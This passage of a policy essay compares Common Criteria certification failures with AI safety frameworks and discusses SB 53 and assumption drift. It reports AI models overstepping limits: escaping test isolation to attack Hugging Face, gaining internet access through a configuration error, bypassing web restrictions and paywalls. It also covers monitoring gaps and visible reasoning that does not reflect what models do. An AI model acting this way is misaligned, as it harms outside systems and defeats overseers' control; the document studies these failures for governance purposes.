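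The certificates did spread the damage, because vendors build certified smartcards around certified chips and their evaluators rely on the earlier results. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of trust* that the certified product with the most dependents was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which 77 other certified products relied on directly or through another component. An evaluator who accepts an earlier certificate is making an assumption, even if nobody lists it.

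It was also hard to trace who had the flawed library. Estonia's government didn't learn that its identity cards were affected until September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. A June memo to all EU members had named two products from another company but not the chip maker. A complete public list of what each card depended on would have helped.

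Minerva, another attack on certified smartcards, shows how a developer can miss a condition documented by someone else. One affected card used a certified cryptographic toolkit with two sets of functions, "secure" and "fast". According to the toolkit's Security Target, the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Janovsky and colleagues write that the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. The card then passed its own evaluation.

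### Sorting the criticisms

These failures need quite different remedies, and only some of them count against writing assumptions down.

| Failure | What it counts against | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 passed under an assumption of friendly users | Assumption lists | A tougher profile, or the assumption printed beside the claim |
| Hikvision assumed that attackers couldn't reach its cameras | Assumption lists | A shared template that the vendor couldn't soften |
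| Vendors ruled known flaws out of scope in secret reports | Assumption lists, and secrecy | Publishing the reasons |
| PIN terminals passed without meeting their requirements | Paid evaluation | A laboratory with no stake in the result |
| Evaluators missed ROCA | The depth of the evaluation, and perhaps who paid for it | Closer study of how the library made keys |
| A card probably used unprotected functions | Nobody checking a declared condition | A test of which functions the card used |
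| Agencies could only buy outdated versions | Slow paperwork | Evaluation alongside development |

An AI developer can add a list of assumptions to its own framework without hiring a laboratory or waiting 18 months for a certificate, so the failures of paid evaluation and slow paperwork don't count against the list. The failures in the first three rows do, and they are arguably worse for AI developers because a framework has no evaluator who could reject an unrealistic assumption.

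Banning assumptions would solve little. Microsoft couldn't have truthfully claimed that Windows 2000 was secure against determined attackers, and without the profile's assumption, customers would have had less warning that it wasn't.

### Replies and reforms

The scheme's defenders can point to real benefits. Officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited thought evaluations had improved how they developed software. These reports come from people who took part in the scheme, but they suggest that having to explain a product to a sceptical outsider is useful even if few customers read the result.

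A second reply is that customers misuse the certificates. Salvatore La Pietra, atsec's president, told FCW that agencies "have to do their homework". Microsoft's *Overview* presented third-party auditing as one part of security, alongside good code, testing and a process for fixing vulnerabilities. This reply is reasonable for a government department with security staff, but much less reasonable for a cardholder in a shop, who can't read a secret evaluation report however diligent she is.

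The main structural reform took the choice of requirements away from the vendor. In 2006, a vendor could get a US evaluation without using a Protection Profile, but the US scheme later moved to strict conformance with profiles it had approved. International recognition also narrowed. By 2018, according to SERTIT, countries in the main recognition agreement were required to accept one another's certificates only if the evaluation was based on a shared profile or covered components up to EAL2. The Hikvision cameras were at EAL2, so they still qualified for recognition without a profile.

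Strict profiles would have stopped Hikvision from writing its own assumptions, but they wouldn't have changed the result for Windows 2000, which already conformed to one. The outcome depends heavily on who writes the profile. Drimer and colleagues describe a 1999 profile for cash machines, written by a group of companies that included manufacturers such as NCR and Diebold. The group "elected not to include any security policy" and missed many problems that were already well known. AI developers writing a shared list of permitted assumptions could easily do the same.

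Critics have proposed further changes. Drimer and colleagues wanted certification bodies to pay outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability they found in a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, which would give the bodies a reason to discipline careless laboratories. Janovsky and colleagues recommended clearer product boundaries and publication of the reasons for treating a vulnerability as out of scope. An AI developer could adopt the last recommendation now by explaining why it leaves out each threat.

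Vendors still want the certificates. In July 2026, SecurityWorldMarket's *Hikvision achieves industry-first EUCC certification for network cameras* (2026) reported that another series of Hikvision cameras had obtained one under the European Union's new scheme, which is based on Common Criteria.

### When there is no customer to take over

The comparison between Common Criteria and AI safety frameworks is weakest on who has to act on an assumption. A company buying a router can read that the device must be kept in a locked room, and then either lock the room or buy a different router. The customer is responsible for meeting the assumption, and has both the power and a reason to do so.

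An AI developer's safety claims depend mostly on its own staff and systems. If it declares that it assumes its employees won't steal a model's weights, readers can't vet those employees or restrict their access, so the developer hasn't passed the duty to anyone. It has only announced that it isn't enforcing an assumption it could at least partly enforce.

Common Criteria doesn't let vendors make assumptions about anything inside the boundary of what is being evaluated. If we draw that boundary around the whole company, it includes the staff, sandboxes and monitoring, so assumptions about them would not be allowed. Anthropic, which decided that its ASL-3 standard needn't withstand sophisticated insiders, would then have to list them as a threat that the standard doesn't counter. This is less comfortable but more accurate than calling employees part of the environment.

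A developer could avoid the problem by drawing the framework's boundary around the model alone and treating everything else as its surroundings. That would repeat the mistake with the cameras, so the boundary should include everything the developer controls.

The PIN terminals are a closer precedent for AI than Windows 2000 is. Cardholders didn't choose the terminal, the laboratory or the type of card, but they could lose their money if the terminal failed. Most people who would suffer from a catastrophic AI failure are in the same position. If the banks had declared their assumption that merchants were honest, a cardholder still couldn't have protected herself from a dishonest one, but she could have used the declaration in a dispute with a bank that insisted its system was secure.

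So for conditions inside the company, a declaration is useful mainly if it makes the developer act. The owner, check and date in each entry are therefore essential, because without them the developer has only admitted that the condition is unenforced.

Some assumptions really do concern other people, and the duty can pass to some of them:

| Who the condition depends on | Example | Can the duty pass to them? | What the developer can still do |
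|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Insiders won't steal the weights | No | Restrict access, monitor it, or admit that the threat remains |
| A testing partner | The test machines are offline | Yes, by contract | Check the connection before each test |
| A cloud provider | Nobody tampers with the rented servers | Yes, by contract | Ask for audit evidence and encrypt the weights |
| Approved users | They won't misuse a model with fewer restrictions | Partly, through terms of use | Screen them and monitor use |
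| Attackers | They have no reliable way around the classifiers | No | Pay outsiders to look for one |
| Rival developers | None will soon have a similar model | Not without a law or an agreement | Publish the evidence that would change its mind |

Partners and cloud providers are most like the customers in Common Criteria, because they can accept a duty and confirm they have carried it out. But Anthropic's experience with Irregular shows that both sides need to know what the duty is.

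A Security Target has no real counterpart to rival developers. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development depends on them, and Anthropic can't make them slow down or tell it the truth. Declaring this sort of assumption is reasonable, since the developer has no way to enforce it.

Attackers can't take on a duty either, and a developer has the most to gain from assuming that they are weak. The Windows 2000 profile covered only casual attackers. Its customers could at least keep their computers off the internet, but the public can't opt out of a biological attack. An entry about attackers should therefore state how skilled the safeguards' testers were, how long they had, and whether they got past the safeguards.

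## The case for flexible wording

Anthropic made the fullest public case for flexible wording in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. Developers argue that safety methods change faster than policy documents, and that rigid promises tempt a company to deny it has reached a threshold. They also argue that no company can bind itself to safeguards its rivals skip, and that a detailed list of weak points would help attackers.

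Most of this is an argument against promises about the future. A label such as "monitored" describes what a safeguard does today, so a developer could accept much of the argument and still label its safeguards.

### Documents that age quickly

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic (2026) notes in its announcement of version 3.0 that they can now browse the web, run code and operate computers, and that each new ability has brought new risks. Test results also go out of date. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

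In October 2024, Anthropic loosened its policy and stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. By version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had concluded that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a more personal account, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, and harder to do the right thing if it didn't. The old policy led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a fairly good bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected the many small improvements that make a company more secure in general. A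 published list of enforced controls could distort priorities in the same way, since staff would naturally focus on whatever was on it.

But parts of Karnofsky's account support declaring assumptions. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights. An early, prominent statement about insiders would have settled this.

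Karnofsky also helped write Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Writing it showed the company where it was weakest and which parts of its safety argument were most "load-bearing". Later, when someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged risky changes without forbidding them. A list of assumptions could work much the same way, and it would stay more current in Anthropic's regular Risk Reports than in the policy itself.

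### A motive to deny the danger

The old policy tied its pause commitment to capability thresholds, and the company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of passing the next ones within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protection against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as disruptive.

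Declaring that a model had passed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

Ambiguous evidence makes this worse, because a company can then defend calling the risk either high or low, and calling it low is much cheaper. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

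Karnofsky had spent a year promoting the change he was arguing for, so his testimony isn't neutral. It is still useful because companies rarely admit that their safety policy gave them a reason to misjudge their own models.

Companies face less of this pressure with labels, since calling a safeguard "monitored" doesn't force them to pause. But if regulators or customers punished companies for long lists of unenforced assumptions, companies would have a reason to leave some off.

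### Safeguards that rivals skip

Version 3.0 describes a collective-action problem, in which a step that would help everyone if all developers took it could backfire if only one did. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to build alone. RAND described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

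Karnofsky thinks the problem is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if they all held back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so they might not want even a mutual pause. He also expects that a company pausing alone, without strong evidence of danger, would look deluded and help its competitors raise money.

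Any company, even one with no interest in safety, could use this argument to excuse almost anything, but that doesn't make the argument false. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but add that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

Their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They thought this made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and then justifies deployment would get much less attention.

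They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options:

1. Anthropic could keep the commitment and actually pause, which it believed would mean falling behind.
2. It could keep the commitment and use the policy's escape clause when the time came. This would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks.

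Williams and Freund preferred the third because they thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought its commitment to do so was worth less than it appeared. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

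The escape clause shows why the placement of an assumption matters. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, but put this in a footnote. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. If the policy had stated, beside the pause commitment, that the commitment depended on competitors' behaviour, fewer people would have misunderstood it.

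### A map for attackers

The worry about attackers applies more strongly to a list of assumptions than to a promise. If Anthropic had announced in early 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic, a malicious contractor would have known that those classifiers wouldn't catch their requests.

Developers can handle much of this by redacting entries. Anthropic's policy already allows it to redact Risk Reports to protect public safety, among other reasons. California law also allows redactions, but the developer has to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A list could therefore include an entry such as "one assumption about classifier coverage, withheld until we fix the gap". That entry would frustrate readers, but people outside the company would at least know there was something to ask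 about.

Some entries would not help an attacker. Anthropic has already said publicly that its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and presumably decided that this was safe to publish. Developers should have to justify secrecy for each entry, since they could otherwise cite security in general to withhold the whole list.

### What California law rewards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

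The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, safety incidents and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection or require developers to separate enforced safeguards from unenforced ones.

| What the developer does | How SB 53 treats it |
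|---|---|
| Fails to follow its own framework | A violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| Makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework | A violation with the same maximum, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable |
| Weakens its framework | Allowed, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |

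Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity or a large number of violations would probably hurt a company more than a single penalty.

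The duty to comply gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Suppose a framework promises that staff will check every test machine's internet connection before each test. Missing one check would violate the framework, and arguably the law. A framework that says staff "aim to" check is very hard to violate. A cautious lawyer would prefer the second wording even at a company that has never missed a check.

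The rule on false statements, however, gives companies some reason to declare their assumptions, although no court seems to have ruled on this yet. If a test machine is online, "Our test machines have no internet access" is false, but "We rely on our partner to keep the machines offline, and last checked in January" is still true. The exception for good faith might protect a company that made the first statement, but only if its belief was reasonable, which may be hard to show if nobody had checked.

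According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

### Specific claims and vague ones

General consumer-protection law also gives companies a reason to be vague. American courts often treat vague boasts as "puffery", which no reasonable person would rely on, whereas a specific false statement about a safeguard can count as deception. Securities law makes a similar distinction for statements to investors. That distinction became more important for Anthropic in 2026, when it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

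The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". But according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs for weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

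OpenAI can contest these allegations, but they show why a specific assurance is risky. If OpenAI had said only that it was working towards closer oversight, the state would have had much less to call misleading, though it could still have sued over the attack itself. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

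General laws also apply to conduct that SB 53 may not cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. Prosecutors can also use a developer's blog posts and press statements, so keeping its framework vague doesn't by itself protect it from lawsuits.

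### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken SB 53 concerned how to read one requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's High category for cybersecurity.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group argued that a High cybersecurity rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

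OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

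One critic, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

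OpenAI's timing is hard to defend. A company that explains an ambiguous safety rule only when it releases a model can choose the reading that suits that model. OpenAI's reading may still have been reasonable, because a model that can't act alone for long is probably less able to carry out a harmful plan. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Labelling the safeguards as enforced or monitored wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about when the safeguards applied. A list of assumptions would have helped more. An entry could have read, "We are releasing this model without these safeguards because we believe it lacks long-range autonomy. We have only indirect tests of this." OpenAI disclosed much of this in its safety report, but readers of the framework had no way to know that the safeguards depended on whether the model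 had long-range autonomy.

The dispute also complicates Karnofsky's argument about thresholds. OpenAI openly declared that its model had reached the High category rather than denying it, and the disagreement was over what the threshold required. Vague wording may therefore make it easier for a developer to admit a dangerous capability, but only because the admission commits the developer to less.

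The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had apparently not announced any action on this complaint. In September, the Midas Project made another complaint, alleging that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

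### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI say they keep a compliance framework beside the voluntary one because the two documents serve different purposes. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the measures it considers most important, without covering every legal duty. The definitions of catastrophic risk also differ. Under SB 53, a foreseeable and material risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the term for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence.

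OpenAI similarly described its governance framework as covering specific legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them.

Having separate documents also offers a legal advantage. If the compliance framework is the one SB 53 requires a company to follow, the company can put its more ambitious plans in the other document with less risk of a penalty for missing them. OpenAI published its governance framework about three months after the Codex dispute. The dispute may not have been the reason, since European rules also required a document, but it must have made the advantage obvious.

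Critics see flexible wording as a way to avoid binding promises. Calvin described Anthropic's compliance framework as weaker than its voluntary policy and objected that nothing in it bound the company's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the compliance framework and the version 3.0 changes as necessary for flexibility.

The separation may give companies less protection than they expect. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that the voluntary document counts too. The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document it appears in. The main problem for readers is that a safeguard can be worded differently in the two documents, and they may not know which version the company considers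 binding.

### Would everything become aspirational?

If the law required labels, companies might protect themselves by calling every safeguard aspirational. Nobody has tried mandatory labels on safety frameworks, so this prediction has not been tested directly, but Anthropic's recent behaviour gives it some support. When its hardest future requirements came close to applying, the company moved many of them into recommendations for the industry.

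However, Anthropic kept a firm promise to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections while softening its promises about safeguards it didn't know how to build. This suggests that companies would mostly use the aspirational label for real aspirations, as intended.

A company would also harm itself by mislabelling a working safeguard. A developer that called a working firewall "aspirational" would be falsely telling customers, insurers and regulators that it had no firewall. The label "monitored" is easier to abuse, because a company could apply it to a system that checks very little.

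To reduce these problems, the law should let developers label a control "enforced" without promising to keep it. A developer could write "enforced since March 2026, and we may replace it with something better". Readers would then know what protects them now, and the developer could still change its method. If the law punished developers for changing an enforced control, they would soon stop using the word "enforced".

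Legislators could also require a minimum set of enforced controls, so that companies couldn't label their way out of them. For tests of a model's hacking ability, the set might be quite short:

- A barrier blocks outgoing connections by default.
- An automatic check confirms this before every test.
- The test stops automatically if a connection gets through.

Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. OpenAI already describes blocked connections and automatic stops, so rules like these should be feasible for the largest companies, though they might be harder for smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that tougher rules could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

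A legal minimum could become outdated, as Anthropic's own lists of controls did. The law could reduce this risk by specifying the result, such as "the model can't reach outside systems", and letting the developer choose the mechanism. California's Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and legislators could add the minimum controls to that review. Companies could still call everything above the minimum aspirational, but a reader would know that the minimum controls were supposed to exist.

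## Whether declared assumptions stay true

Assumption drift occurs when an assumption that was true when written becomes false while the document still relies on it. A developer's list of assumptions can be accurate in January and contain several false ones by March. This can happen without any dishonesty, and readers see nothing unusual because the wording stays the same.

Drift can happen in several ways:

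- The system becomes more capable. Isolation software that held one model may not hold the next.
- More people use it, or use it for more things. An assumption about trained employees may not be true of contractors.
- The surroundings change, as when a partner reconfigures its network.
- A control lapses because someone turns it off and nobody turns it back on.
- The developer narrows the text to fit what it actually does.

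In the last case, the statement stays true but covers less than it did, and only people who remember the old version are left with a false belief.

Drift is probably a bigger problem for AI developers than for router manufacturers. A router does much the same job for its whole life, whereas a frontier developer releases a new model every few months, connects it to new tools and gives more people access to it.

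### Ariane 5 and the velocity of Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to an assumption about velocity that engineers had made for its predecessor, Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's inertial reference system, a computer that works out the rocket's position and movement. Its software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven values that could cause an error in such a conversion. They protected only four, partly to save processing time. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true for Ariane 4.

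Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number became too large, and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The calculation wasn't useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it because it worked on Ariane 4.

The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The board found no justification in the source code for leaving the values unprotected, and thought the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. So recording an assumption somewhere isn't enough. An entry such as "horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range, recheck for any new rocket" might have prompted someone to look at the new trajectory.

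The backup failed because it shared the assumption. An AI developer with two sandboxes built on the same software has the same problem.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers from blocking contractors' traffic. The setting also turned off logging, so the failure left no record for reviewers to find. About 50,000 people had access this way, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

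Anthropic later used a model to check every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The harm was therefore probably small, but Anthropic's safety claim had been wrong. Its February Risk Report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since revised its rating for February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely.

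A lapse like this is fairly easy to catch once someone has written down the assumption, which here was that the classifiers covered every route outsiders could use to reach a model. Every day, staff could send a harmless test message through each route that the classifiers should block. If the model answered, staff would learn of the gap within a day instead of after eleven months.

### Narrowing the text

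Anthropic amended its policy on 14 May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. Later that month, it announced that its ASL-3 protections were in force.

That announcement was easier to defend under the amended standard than under the earlier one. Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop such insiders, so the amendment could have been a clarification. But Anthropic amended the standard only days before it took effect, and it's hard to rule out that the company adjusted the requirement to match the security it had managed to build. A customer who had read the earlier version before seeing the announcement could easily have thought the protection was broader than it was.

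In 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" threat actors to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, because Anthropic reportedly also says they may give relevant threat actors significant uplift.

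Anthropic made both changes openly. The 2025 amendment is in the policy's change log, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. A new threshold can also be better than the old one, particularly if the old one was too vague to apply. But a change log is most useful if the developer also states in it whether the current models and safeguards would have passed under the old wording, because otherwise readers can't easily distinguish a better requirement from a weaker one.

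### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure this ability. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

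OpenAI had relied on the isolation to hold. It also had a monitoring system, but had focused it on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In its August account, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the runs in which models used tools. The model that escaped was not being monitored. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

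That underestimate probably mattered most. If staff believe a model can't break out of a sandbox, they will think the sandbox is good enough and that monitoring the model would waste computing power. One mistaken belief weakened two safeguards that might have looked independent on a list of assumptions.

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, so it depends on a similar belief that a model below Critical is safe enough to test without them. OpenAI had apparently not given the models that escaped a Critical rating, and it said that Astra, which it later rated Critical, wasn't involved. That belief was more plausible in April 2025, when models were much worse at hacking.

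The flaw in the isolation software may have existed for a long time without causing trouble. But OpenAI now had models that could find it, so this is a case of drift and not just a bad assumption from the start.

### What OpenAI made compulsory

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume. Many items were still on hold in mid-August.

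OpenAI had already relied on isolation, and it then required stronger isolation for any work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model. It also added network controls designed so that compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. These controls directly addressed the assumption that had failed.

OpenAI had monitored only some runs, but it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. From 7 August, the requirement covered every use of Astra with tools. In this report's terms, OpenAI replaced an unenforced assumption that the unmonitored runs were harmless with a monitored control.

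The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running the models) that it covers. The requirement doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, so the total is less than a fifth of the company's computing power, but it's still expensive. An assumption adds no expense until it fails, so a company under pressure to move quickly will tend to make more assumptions than it should.

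The alert target is 30 minutes, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the work. A model could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, or longer if the system detects the sign late.

One assumption behind the monitoring itself is that a model's visible reasoning, which the system's automated investigators read when it is available, reflects what the model is really doing. Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found this isn't always true. Pachocki said that OpenAI was aware of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. If newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, a control labelled "monitored" could become weaker even if the developer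 didn't change it.

An entry for a monitored control should include the proportion of planted violations the monitor caught and the model the developer used for the test. A result from an older model would be a reason to test again.

In September, within weeks of OpenAI's new arrangements, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, EconoTimes reports. The isolation had failed again, even though it was now compulsory, but this time OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the failure. This is fairly good evidence for having both safeguards, and for not assuming that a safeguard works because it is required.

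By November, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal uses involving tools and had assigned teams of models to try to escape from its environments. It had also made the pause automatic when a research model reaches the internet, so the response to that breach was now an enforced control rather than something OpenAI expected staff to do.

### Anthropic's missed incident and the real websites

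Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a developer can look for a failed assumption and still miss part of the failure. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and found three incidents the next day. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could affirm that there were no others.

The first review missed another incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and it overlooked a set of tests that had also been online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the missing set in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then ran the much larger search of 481 million transcripts.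 A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those.

In October, Anthropic reported another set of problems. These concerned what its models did on the live internet, both in evaluations and in ordinary internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

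- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

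These cases involved a different assumption, though. Anthropic had been wrong about the network in the earlier tests, whereas here it wrongly expected a model with web access to stay within certain limits. A firewall check would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the model's behaviour.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so those tests relied on a restriction instead of the model's good behaviour. Without live access, Anthropic can learn less about how a model behaves on real websites. The suspension also doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the actions had taken place, so Anthropic still has to assume the model will behave well there.

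Two months earlier, when OpenAI announced its pause, Axios had reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. The October cases were minor, so they don't necessarily contradict this. But the claim was a factual one about how well the safeguards worked, and readers couldn't tell when Anthropic had last checked it or what would change its mind.

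### How quickly a list goes out of date

A simple calculation shows how fast drift can affect a whole list of assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often those in safety frameworks fail.

Suppose a developer declares 20 assumptions. Each has a 2% chance of becoming false in any month, and they fail independently. That isn't especially pessimistic, because an assumption with this failure rate would last about four years on average. The chance that all 20 are still true after *m* months is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 × *m* times, so the chance that at least one has failed is:

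**1 − 0.98^(20 × m)**

The probability that at least one assumption has become false is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%, after three months and 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%, after six. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so on these numbers the list in its latest report would usually contain at least one false assumption before the next report appeared. After six months, the expected number of false assumptions is a little over two.

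The same formula shows how much frequent checks help, if they always find a failure and staff correct it at once:

| Time since every assumption was last checked | Chance that at least one is now false |
|---|---|
| One day | 1% |
| One week | 9% |
| One month | 33% |
| Three months | 70% |
| Six months | 91% |

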